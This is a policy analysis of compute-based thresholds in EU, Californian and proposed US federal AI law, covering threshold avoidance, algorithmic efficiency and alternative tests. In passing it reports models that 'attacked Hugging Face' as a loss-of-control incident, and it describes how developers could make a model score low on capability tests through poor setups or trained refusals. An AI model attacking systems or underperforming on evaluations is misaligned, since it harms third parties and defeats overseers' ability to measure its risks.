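Sora is the only product in the table that probably exceeded the threshold. OpenAI delayed its release in the EU, but also in the United Kingdom, which has no compute threshold, and later released it in both at the same time. Tencent's licence for a later video model similarly excludes the EU, the United Kingdom and South Korea.

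The dates are further evidence against avoidance. The EU gave models already on its market by August 2025 two more years to comply, so a developer worried about the duties had a reason to release early, but these companies held models back. Meta may have had the AI Act in mind when it complained of unpredictability, since the Act became law that summer. If so, it was reacting to the Act in general, because the models it withheld were below the threshold, where the duties are lighter.

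### Positions on the EU code of practice

The EU published its code of practice for general-purpose models in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a company that refuses has the same legal duties and must show in some other way that it meets them. Refusing to sign doesn't let a company avoid the threshold, though it may indicate which rules the company objects to.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the whole code. Meta refused, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and called the copyright provisions an overreach. The safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, so xAI accepted the commitments linked to the 10^25 threshold and rejected those that also apply to smaller models.

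Some large American developers have also asked for stricter rules at home. OpenAI urged California to strengthen SB 53 after its models attacked Hugging Face, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). IT之家 reports that Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 since June 2026. A company can publicly support a rule and still arrange its work to avoid it, but lowering the threshold tenfold would make that much harder for Anthropic.

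### Chinese developers training abroad

Chinese companies have moved training to other countries. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that four engineers had flown from Beijing to Malaysia that March with suitcases full of hard drives containing training data. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest models in Southeast Asian data centres.

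Chinese companies trained models abroad to get access to advanced chips, which they could still legally rent there at the time despite US export controls. The Financial Times dated the increase in overseas training to April 2025. That month the US restricted sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, but no compute threshold changed.

Developers would also have little reason to go to Malaysia to avoid a threshold, because China has no compute threshold and the EU's duties don't depend on where training takes place. The cluster that the Wall Street Journal described was fairly small. If each server held eight H100 chips running at 40 per cent of peak speed, the cluster would have needed about four months to perform 10^25 operations.

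This movement shows that developers will relocate training when a rule depends on where the chips are and the benefit of moving is large enough. Relocating brings no such benefit under laws that apply to whoever releases a model.

### What a developer would gain by training less

A developer that cuts a run to stay below a threshold saves money on compute and compliance but gets a weaker model. One way to measure the loss is the time better training methods would take to make up for the missing compute. In most published estimates, training efficiency improves about threefold to sixfold a year. The table applies both rates to runs cut to 10^26 operations, with savings based on the rental price that Heim and Koessler assumed.

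| Planned run | Compute cost saved | Setback at threefold a year | Setback at sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 × 10^26 | $14 million | 2 months | 5 weeks |
| 2 × 10^26 | $70 million | 8 months | 5 months |
| 10^27 | $630 million | 25 months | 15 months |

For a run planned at 10^25, the savings are a tenth as large and the setbacks are the same. A developer loses little from a small cut, because the last part of a well-planned run should be worth only slightly more than it costs, but a large cut gives up compute worth much more than it cost. Avoidance therefore makes sense mainly for developers whose planned runs are slightly above a threshold.

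Published estimates of compliance costs are few and rough. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute had several language models read an early version of New York's RAISE Act and estimate the work it would require. Their estimates for the first year ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours, or $214,000 to $562,000 at an assumed $200 an hour. Complying with the EU duties probably costs considerably more, since they include evaluating and securing the model, but many large developers would do some of this work anyway.

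Suppose EU compliance costs a laboratory with $10 billion in revenue $5 million a year, or 0.05 per cent of that revenue. Falling several months behind its rivals would almost certainly cost it more. Keeping one model below the threshold would save only part of the $5 million, because the laboratory would need the same staff and procedures for its other large models. In California, it would have to keep every model below 10^26 to avoid the duty to have a safety framework.

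By contrast, a start-up planning a run of 1.2 × 10^25 operations would spend about $8.4 million on it at Heim and Koessler's price. If compliance costs this company $2 million, cutting the run to 10^25 saves a total of $3.4 million, or two-fifths of the original compute budget. The cut also means a delay of one or two months, which may be acceptable to a company that isn't competing for first place.

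The same start-up has little reason to avoid the threshold in the American laws, because they place only light duties on companies with revenue of $500 million or less. The EU has no revenue test, so small companies whose models would fall just above 10^25 are the most likely to avoid its threshold. David Sacks made a similar argument on 30 November 2026, when he said that a 10^25 threshold could impose costs on smaller developers and give better-funded laboratories an advantage (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026).

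These sums leave out risks that are harder to measure in money. A developer may worry less about paperwork than about revealing its methods to a regulator, or about the Commission's power to withdraw a model from the market. A large laboratory has more to lose from either, so it may have a stronger incentive to avoid the rules than the direct costs alone would create.

### Cohere's prediction

In July 2024, Cohere, a Canadian company that develops language models, warned that thresholds could encourage developers to "game" them instead of addressing risks. It made this warning in *The Limits of Thresholds*, a primer for policymakers, but cited no developer that had done so. Cohere had an interest in the question because the rules might apply to it.

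Most of the primer's evidence concerns ordinary efficiency. Cohere pointed out, for instance, that Meta's Llama 3 8B outperformed Falcon 180B, a much larger model from the United Arab Emirates. By the standard formula, Meta used about a fifth as much compute to train its model. Both models were far below every threshold, so neither developer had a threshold to avoid. The example supports Cohere's claim that compute is an imperfect guide to capability, but it isn't evidence about whether developers game the thresholds.

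Kaplan has since raised a similar concern about a different limit. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that laboratories agree on limits based partly on pre-training loss. According to Radar Digital, Kaplan warned that a limit on pre-training alone could push developers to do more reinforcement learning. A threshold on total compute avoids this problem because it also counts compute used for reinforcement learning.

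### How a bunching test works

Economists can look for avoidance without knowing anyone's motives. If a rule makes it costly to cross a threshold, some companies that would have been slightly above it will stay slightly below. The data should then show what economists call bunching, with more companies just under the threshold and fewer just over it than there would be without the rule.

A well-known example comes from France, where many labour laws applied to firms with 50 or more employees. These firms had to set up a works council and share profits with staff. Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, studied French firms between 1995 and 2007. In most countries the number of firms falls smoothly as size increases, but in France it rose just before 50 employees and then dropped sharply.

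To measure the effect, economists fit a smooth curve to the number of firms at each size well away from the threshold, and use it to predict how many to expect near it. The difference between the predicted and actual counts shows how many firms changed their size. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen combined this method with a model of how firms choose their size, and estimated that the laws had the same effect as a 2.3 per cent tax on labour.

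A gap in the data doesn't always mean that companies changed their conduct. Philippe Askenazy, Thomas Breda and Vladimir Pecheu later found that some French firms had under-reported their number of employees, which explained part of the bunching. An AI developer could similarly choose favourable assumptions within the Commission's 30 per cent margin of error and report a total just below 10^25 without changing its training.

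### Why the test is weak for AI models

The French study used records of a whole population of firms, but Kumar and Manning counted only about 30 AI models above the European threshold of 10^25 operations in April 2025, and two above the American threshold of 10^26. With so few models, a similar test was nearly impossible at the European threshold and impossible at the American one.

If 30 models were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 10^25 and 10^26, about 2.4 of them should lie within 20 per cent of the lower threshold. Finding none there might suggest avoidance, but it would happen by chance about 8 per cent of the time. Kumar and Manning's forecasts imply roughly 84 models between the thresholds by the end of 2028. If those were spread the same way, about seven should be in that range. Finding none would then have a probability of about 0.1 per cent, which would be hard to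 attribute to chance.

This calculation assumes that the compute totals are known. Epoch AI's estimates from benchmark scores are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. With an error of that size, a model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations could be estimated at anywhere from 4 × 10^24 to 2 × 10^25. Such errors would spread a cluster of models below the threshold across both sides of it, so even widespread avoidance might be undetectable in the estimates.

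The available lists also cover mostly models above the threshold. Epoch AI searched for models above 10^25 and made no complete list of those just below. The Commission has a similar problem, because providers notify it about models above the threshold. It could see that few models were just above the threshold, but not whether unusually many were just below it.

Even a real cluster of models just below a threshold could have a cause other than avoidance. Developers often choose a model's size to suit common hardware, and several companies have released models of about 70 billion parameters. Meta's Llama 3 70B and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B both fall slightly below the EU threshold, and their similar sizes and amounts of training data are enough to explain this. An analyst would need to check whether such clusters also appear at compute totals with no legal significance, or appeared before the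 law existed.

For these reasons, a study of whether AI models bunch just below the thresholds would have shown little so far, and no well-known one exists. Kumar and Manning counted the models above each threshold and forecast future numbers, but didn't test whether there were fewer than expected.

### Better algorithms as an alternative explanation

Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, as would be expected if Anthropic were avoiding the American threshold. Kaplan says that better algorithms made larger runs unnecessary.

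Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress by this effect: with better algorithms and data, a developer needs less compute to reach the same capability. Several estimates of the rate are close together. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three of them:

- Epoch AI found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a gain of 2.8-fold a year.
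- Gundlach and colleagues estimated a gain of about threefold a year, after allowing for competition and falling hardware prices.
- Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed in 2025 that the gain was about fourfold a year.

Ho and colleagues estimated a higher gain, about sixfold a year, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025). They combined results from many benchmarks into a single capability scale, which let them compare models that had never been tested on the same benchmarks.

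*Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a post on LessWrong, gives a far higher figure. A commenter objects that the figure depends on models such as Grok 3 and Llama, whose developers are widely believed to have used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later models could match them with less compute. The commenter suggests measuring separately how fast developers catch up with efficient models and with inefficient ones. The lower estimates are more relevant to Anthropic, whose models were already near the frontier.

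Even these gains are large enough to explain Anthropic's totals. A capability that took 3 × 10^26 operations one year would take 10^26 the next with a threefold gain, or 5 × 10^25 with a sixfold gain. A developer could therefore end up at or below the American threshold without cutting a training run to avoid it.

Individual models with similar capabilities can also differ greatly in training compute. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, DeepSeek-R1 scores 139.3 and Grok 3 scores 138.7. The companies released them within a few weeks of each other in early 2025. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP by the standard formula, including post-training, while Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 3 is more than 100 times higher. Export controls limited DeepSeek's supply of chips, so it had a reason to use less compute regardless of safety law.

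The comparison of GPT-4o and o1 in Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* suggests that reasoning training is one source of such gains. The best score on the Capabilities Index has also risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before, and this acceleration began at about the time reasoning models appeared.

However, algorithmic efficiency explains only how a developer could reach the frontier with less than 10^26 operations, not why a company with plenty of chips would stop there, since better algorithms also make larger runs more productive. For years, developers improved their algorithms while their largest runs kept growing. Anthropic may have had commercial reasons to stop, since smaller models cost less to run for customers and leave more chips for research. But rapid algorithmic progress is also compatible with a wish to stay below the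 threshold.

Other facts make it unlikely that Anthropic was avoiding the threshold. The company said that many of its models took considerably less than 10^26 operations, but a developer trying to stay under the threshold would normally use most of the compute it allowed. The statement also does not rule out some models above 10^26, and a single one would be enough to subject Anthropic to most of its Californian duties.

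Outsiders have difficulty identifying the cause of a developer's progress, as loss data from OpenAI show. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) examined figures for 13 models that OpenAI had tested on text from its own codebase. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Better algorithms, larger training runs or more training on code could each produce such a change. Without OpenAI's compute totals, outsiders can't tell from the loss curve how much each contributed.

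### Evidence that would separate efficiency from avoidance

Outsiders could tell the two apart more easily if developers published a compute total for every model. The table compares what each explanation predicts.

| Evidence | Better methods | Avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| Compute totals | Spread widely below the threshold | Many just below it |
| Timing | Totals fall when new methods appear | Totals fall when a law passes or takes effect |
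| End of training | More compute would not have been worth its price | The developer stopped although more compute was worth its price |
| Unusual steps | Each saves money or improves the model | Some make sense only if they lower the legal total |
| A change in the threshold | Totals stay much the same | The cluster moves to the new threshold |

Developers' internal plans would be the most direct evidence. A document showing that a developer planned to use 1.3 × 10^26 operations and then cut the run to 9.8 × 10^25 on legal advice would establish that it changed that model's training to avoid the threshold.

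Changing the threshold would make it possible to test for avoidance without access to such plans. If California lowered its threshold to 10^25, developers that had been avoiding 10^26 would no longer have a reason to stay below it. Those with frontier models would probably let their training compute rise past 10^26, since cutting a run tenfold to stay under the new threshold would set them back by more than a year. If their training compute stayed below 10^26, efficiency would be a better explanation than avoidance.

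## Proposals to align or replace the thresholds

Anthropic has proposed that the United States lower its threshold to 10^25 operations, the EU's figure, but only for large developers. A bipartisan bill in Congress would keep 10^26 and override most state rules. California must review its definitions by 1 January 2027, and the European Commission can change the EU figure without new legislation. Other proposals would replace the fixed number with one that changes over time, or with a test based on the developer's size or the model's abilities.

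### Lowering the American threshold to 10^25

Anthropic (2026) published its *Advanced AI Framework* in June, mainly for the US federal government. The framework proposes duties for developers that develop models taking more than 10^25 FLOP to train and that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

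This would add most of the models between the thresholds, such as GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B and several of the 2026 Claude models. Their developers would have to test for catastrophic risks from biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research. They would also have to publish a risk report every six months and give an independent evaluator access to their most capable models.

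Anthropic's conditions would exempt some developers that California regulates. California places light duties on any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, whatever its revenue. Under Anthropic's conditions, a start-up with such a model would have no duties if it earned $200 million a year and spent $600 million on research. However, the spending condition would cover a company with little revenue and billions of dollars of investment, which California leaves in its lower tier, with only the light duties.

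Adopting the EU's compute threshold would not reproduce the EU's coverage. The EU has no company-size test, so a small company with a model trained on 3 × 10^25 operations would still have safety duties only in Europe. The compute totals could also differ, because the framework doesn't specify whether compute used to generate synthetic data counts.

By October, Anthropic had turned the framework into a draft federal bill and shown it to a few congressional offices. Politico published a leaked copy on 16 October. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the draft translated the framework's ideas into legislative language. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces his statement.

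Safety advocates attacked the draft as too weak, even though its compute threshold is a tenth of the one in the rival bill before Congress. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court to block a model. The model would have to pose an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026).

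Anthropic said within days that it would revise the draft, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Cimino promised to change the language on state law and was open to reconsidering the level of harm, which Anthropic had copied from California. He did not list the compute threshold among the main criticisms. A lower threshold brings more models under a law, but the duties it imposes can still be weak.

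### Whether 10^25 would reach start-ups

David Sacks objected from the other side, writing on 17 October that the draft "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", in a post quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). In late November he added that 10^25 is about a hundredth of the compute used to train leading models, based on his high estimate of 10^27.

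If the draft keeps the framework's size conditions, most of this objection no longer applies. At the rental price that Heim and Koessler assumed, a run of 10^25 operations costs about $7 million. A start-up that could just afford one such run would meet the size conditions only if it spent more than 140 times as much on research every year or had over $500 million in AI revenue. With that much revenue, it could presumably afford a compliance team.

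In August, Dario Amodei gave a similar answer to the charge that Anthropic favours regulation because it shuts out rivals. According to Fortune (2026), he said the company tries to write proposals that slow frontier developers and give smaller competitors an advantage. He noted that many of the rules Anthropic has supported exempt companies with low revenue or spending.

Sacks's argument is harder to dismiss because it includes the word "eventually". As chips become cheaper, ordinary AI companies will train models above 10^25 FLOP, and only the size conditions will exempt them. More companies will also pass $500 million in AI revenue as the industry grows.

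Two gaps in the framework's definitions could speed this up. It doesn't define "AI-derived revenue", so if a company adds an AI assistant to accounting software that brings in $600 million a year, all of that revenue might count, or very little of it might. The framework also leaves open whether a company that fine-tunes someone else's large model has "developed" it. If fine-tuning counts, the law could apply to successful software companies that have never trained a large model from scratch. Congress could prevent this with tighter definitions. The framework also calls for a government agency to review the criteria at least once a year, so officials would have a chance to correct the scope.

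### The FRONTIER Act

Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) on 23 July, with Lori Trahan as the leading Democratic sponsor. The bill defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its wording on how to count them is nearly the same as California's. It would therefore add few, if any, models to those the states already cover. It would change which developers have the heavier duties and what those duties are.

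All frontier developers would have to publish their risk assessments when they deploy a model, which California requires only of large ones. A developer would count as large if, over the previous three years, it had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It would then need a yearly audit and a safety framework that meets federal minimum standards. A developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in spending would also have to hire a government-licensed organisation to judge whether its safeguards are adequate.

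The table applies the rules to four hypothetical companies that release their models in the EU and the United States. All their revenue comes from AI, and their revenue and spending have been steady for three years.

| Revenue and AI spending per year | Largest model | EU | California | Anthropic's framework | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 million; $300 million | 3 × 10^25 | Full duties | None | None | None |
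| $20 billion; $12 billion | 8 × 10^25 | Full duties | None | Full duties | None |
| $200 million; $600 million | 2 × 10^26 | Full duties | Light duties | None | Large-developer duties |
| $10 million; $1.5 billion | 2 × 10^26 | Full duties | Light duties | Full duties | Basic duties |

The second company is one of the world's largest AI developers, but neither California nor the FRONTIER Act would place frontier duties on it. The fourth stays in the bill's lowest tier because a developer must meet both the revenue test and the spending test to move up, so a research company with no product could spend $5 billion and stay in that tier.

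The two federal proposals also differ on incident reporting. The FRONTIER Act would require a report of any loss of control over a frontier model, even if nobody were hurt. Anthropic's framework keeps California's condition that the loss of control must cause death or injury. The bill's definition of an incident would therefore cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face, but its compute threshold could still exclude the model involved. Anthropic's framework would remove any obstacle from the compute threshold, but its definition would still exclude such an attack if it caused no death or injury.

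The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who could raise the compute threshold by regulation but not lower it. This limit could conflict with the official's duty to try to cover the models that present catastrophic risk and to take better algorithms into account. Better algorithms let developers reach a dangerous capability with less compute, and if such a model appeared at 5 × 10^25 operations, the official could not lower the threshold to cover it. Supporters could answer that Congress, not an agency, should decide whether to regulate more companies. The restriction protects smaller developers from an overreaching official, but it could leave the threshold out of date for years.

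One provision could apply to models below the 10^26 threshold. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, and unless the order provided otherwise, the suspension would also cover any later model trained substantially on the suspended model's outputs. A developer subject to the order therefore couldn't avoid it by distilling the model into a smaller one.

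### What the bill would do to state law

The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of such laws. States could still protect children, regulate how businesses use AI and set rules for their own purchases. California's whistleblower protections would probably survive, since they don't fall under any of the three areas.

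States might also lose the ability to cover models between the thresholds. The ban on incident-reporting rules refers to any "AI model", so it would seem to block a state law requiring reports from developers of models above 10^25. A state would have a better argument for requiring safety frameworks at that level. The ban on safety-framework rules concerns catastrophic risks, which the bill defines by reference to frontier models, and a model below 10^26 isn't a frontier model.

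If courts rejected that argument, the bill would make the gap with Europe harder to close, because states could no longer lower their own thresholds and any reduction would have to come from Congress. The ban has no end date, whereas the June draft by the same two sponsors limited it to three years. Anthropic's framework is narrower, recommending that Congress override state law only if the federal rules are at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures.

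The House referred the bill to two committees on the day Obernolte introduced it, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). If the bill has not become law when this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### California's review of its definitions

The yearly review by the California Department of Technology covers three definitions in SB 53, and the law gives each one an aim. "Frontier model" should cover models at the frontier of AI development, "frontier developer" should cover companies that are themselves at the frontier, and "large frontier developer" should cover those with ample resources. The department must consider five factors:

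- Similar thresholds in international standards and federal rules. It must align with a federal definition as far as this fits the purposes of SB 53.
- The views of academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies.
- Whether a developer can tell, before it trains or deploys a model, that the law will apply.
- How simple it is to work out who is covered.
- Whether someone other than the developer can verify the answer.

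The duty to align with federal law has little effect for now, because the federal measures that used 10^26 are no longer in force. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, California would have a federal definition to follow, but it could no longer enforce most of the duties that depend on the definition.

The last three factors favour compute over a test of capability, but they don't favour 10^26 over 10^25. With either threshold, a developer can calculate its training compute in advance, and outsiders have the same trouble checking it. The choice therefore depends on which figure better separates frontier models from the rest, and neither does so well. At 10^26, the law misses some of the strongest models of 2026, while lowering the threshold to 10^25 would also cover new models no better than GPT-4.

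Including weak models is probably the less serious mistake. A large developer already has a safety framework and staff to maintain it, so a transparency report on an additional, modest model shouldn't take much work. The burden would be greater for a small developer, which is a reason to pair a lower threshold with a size test. Even the Reason Foundation, which praises SB 53 for its narrow scope, thinks the law's definition of a frontier model could be better.

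The first review may rely partly on old information because the department stopped accepting comments before the Hugging Face attack and six months before Anthropic's disclosure about its 2026 models. The department must assess recent evidence itself, so it can still use the disclosure. If the Legislature then lowered California's threshold, New York and Illinois would still use 10^26, creating a new gap between the states.

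### California's November recommendations

California's Government Operations Agency published a separate report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, in November. Four outside experts advised on it, including Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office. According to the governor, the report recommends that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. It would also let the state order an emergency shutdown and cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor.

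If "all AI companies" is meant literally, the baseline duties would no longer have a threshold, and a five-person company with a small medical model would have to pay for independent testing. That would depart sharply from SB 53, which deliberately spares smaller companies. The state could avoid this by scaling the standards to the risk, but it would then need a way to sort models, and compute would be an obvious candidate. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so the decision will fall to his successor and the Legislature.

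*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues, gives a reason to think carefully about scope now. It lists which companies to cover among the early choices that will shape California's approach for years. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues write that governments that act before they have enough evidence may lock in bad policies, while those that wait for it may leave the public exposed. They think SB 53 eases this dilemma because it makes developers produce evidence that later laws can use.

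This argument for a lower threshold is useful because it doesn't require showing that models just above 10^25 are dangerous. If the law is meant to inform the state about frontier models, the state loses information whenever a strong model falls below the threshold. The argument best supports light duties, such as publishing test results. It gives much less support to audits or limits on release, which are more burdensome and yield less new information about a modest model.

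Some contributors to the Carnegie report, which isn't a company's proposal, have since joined AI companies. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-wrote it, now works at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who was on its advisory group, is now at OpenAI.

### Raising or lowering the EU threshold

If the European Commission amends the 10^25 figure by delegated act, the European Parliament and the member states' governments have three months to object, or six if either asks for more time. The Commission can use the same procedure to add benchmarks and other indicators. A delegated act is much quicker than amending the AI Act itself. The Commission can also use it to either raise or lower the threshold, which the official in the FRONTIER Act cannot do.

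The main reason to raise the EU threshold is the growing number of models above it. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is 165 models by the end of 2028, far more than the ten to twenty that Erben and colleagues think a threshold should cover, and the AI Office has limited staff to examine them. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would roughly halve the number.

A higher threshold would also help the small companies most likely to be just above 10^25, because they could stop preparing notifications and rebuttals for models that nobody considers frontier models.

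The case against raising the EU threshold is that a given amount of compute now produces a much more capable model. If training efficiency improves threefold a year, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP in December 2026 matches one that would have taken 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP in December 2023, when the EU agreed on its threshold. To keep covering the same capability, the Commission would have to lower the threshold to about 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP. That is close to the 10^23 FLOP threshold for ordinary general-purpose models, so the heavier duties would apply to a large part of the industry.

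Article 51 gives cheaper hardware and better algorithms as examples of reasons to amend the 10^25 threshold. Cheaper hardware favours raising it because more companies can pass it, but better algorithms favour lowering it because models below it become more capable.

The disagreement is about whether systemic risk depends on a model's absolute abilities or on its distance from the frontier. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon is still dangerous when more capable models exist. But society may adapt to older capabilities. Once defenders have used the best models to find and fix software flaws, for example, a weaker model will find fewer to exploit. Vaccines and stockpiles take years to build, which suggests that a threshold could safely rise sooner for cyberattacks than for biological weapons, but a single compute figure can't distinguish between the two.

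Raising the EU threshold to 10^26 would exempt fewer models than it appears to, because a model at 5 × 10^25 that matched the leading models would still meet the capability test. But the Commission might then have to find the model and make the case for designating it. Leaving the threshold at 10^25 and accepting rebuttals more readily would keep the burden of proof on the provider, who knows the model best.

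The Commission also has to consider what the United States might do. If the Commission raised its threshold to 10^26 just as Congress adopted 10^25, the gap would reappear, with the lower threshold in the United States.

### Alternatives to a fixed number

| Test | Can a developer know its status before training? | Can outsiders check it? | How a developer could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed compute figure | Yes, from the training plan | Partly, with chip or cloud records | Shift work to uses of compute that don't count |
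| Share of the largest model's compute | Only if the regulator fixes the figure in advance | With more difficulty, as it depends on two companies' totals | Wait for a rival's larger run to raise the figure |
| Developer's revenue or spending | Usually, from its budget | Yes, with audited accounts | Split the business or relabel the spending |
| Capability | Not reliably | Yes, with enough access to the model | Make the model do badly on the test |

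A relative threshold would cover, for example, any model that took at least a tenth as much compute as the largest one so far. It would rise automatically as training runs grew. Kumar and Manning forecast that this rule would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models each year from 2025 to 2028, whereas the yearly number above a fixed threshold keeps rising. A steady number of models would suit a regulator with a small staff.

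In mid-2025, the largest run on Epoch AI's list was Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, so the threshold would have been a tenth of that, 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP. It would have covered GPT-4.5, estimated at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, but not GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 405B. A developer couldn't have calculated the threshold, because companies keep their totals secret. The regulator would have to collect the figures in confidence and announce a threshold each year.

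The more serious weakness is that one very large run would exempt other models. If a company trained a model with 5 × 10^27 operations, the threshold would rise to 5 × 10^26, and models that had been at the frontier a month earlier would no longer be covered, even though they were no safer than before. The large run might not even produce the best model. A law could reduce the problem by basing the threshold on the average of the five largest runs or by capping it.

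### Testing the developer

A proposal published by the Carnegie Endowment (2025) would make the developer, rather than the model, the main object of regulation. Duties might begin once a company spent a certain amount each year on AI research or compute. Regulators would then look at the company's procedures and activities as a whole. Some rules for particular models and uses would remain, but with less weight.

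This approach would solve several problems with counting training compute. Money spent on experiments, synthetic data, reward models and teacher models would all count, so a developer couldn't avoid the threshold by shifting work among them. Splitting a training run into four wouldn't help either, since the total cost would stay the same. The law would also apply to a company that kept its best model for its own research.

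Accounts are easier to audit than training runs, but companies have some choice in how they classify their spending. A developer might record part of its AI research as product maintenance, for example. The FRONTIER Act is meant to limit this by counting all spending on AI development, training, security and evaluation, however the company treats it for tax or financial reporting. It also adds together the spending of companies under common control.

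A spending test alone can miss very large models. At Heim and Koessler's price, $1 billion pays for about 1.4 × 10^27 operations, so a company could train a model with 5 × 10^26 operations for about $350 million and stay under the limit. Staff and other research would add to its spending, but a small team that copied published methods might need little of either. The test can also cover companies that pose none of the risks in question, such as a carmaker that spends $2 billion a year on self-driving software.

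Anthropic's framework and the FRONTIER Act address the second problem by combining a size test with a compute threshold. This exempts the carmaker if it trains no large general-purpose model, provided the law defines the models narrowly enough. But the combination makes the first problem worse, because the heavier duties apply only to developers that meet both tests.

### Testing the model's capabilities

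A capability test comes closest to measuring what lawmakers care about. For example, a legal threshold of 135 on Anthropic's capability index would have separated Claude 3.7 Sonnet from versions 3.5 and 3.6, although all three had nearly the same loss after pre-training. Anthropic accepts in its framework that a capability threshold may make sense as the compute needed for a dangerous model falls.

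A developer can estimate a model's abilities from smaller versions, but some abilities appear suddenly, so the developer can't be sure of the result until training ends. By then it is too late for the law to require protection against theft during training. A company planning its budget also couldn't tell whether it would need a compliance programme. California's review must consider whether developers can know in advance if the law will cover them.

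Capability is easier to verify than compute in one respect, because outsiders can test a released model without knowing how much compute was used to train it. The result still depends on how hard the testers try. A model may fail a hacking test when it has to answer at once but pass when it has tools and several hours. A developer that wanted a low score could give testers a poor setup, or train the model to refuse the relevant questions even though users could later undo the refusals. The law would have to specify the test conditions and update the test as models improved, and officials would need direct access to models that companies had not released.

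LawAI, a legal research organisation, recommended to California's policy working group that lawmakers use compute as an initial filter and supplement it with capability evaluations. It suggested judging definitions by how well they track risk, how hard they are to circumvent, how clear they are and how easily they can adapt to change. It also advised lawmakers to have a body with enough information and expertise update them.

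This is the first-filter approach that Heim and Koessler favour. It needs a second way to cover efficient models that fall below the threshold, such as the Commission's power to designate them. Neither the FRONTIER Act nor SB 53 has one for ordinary duties.
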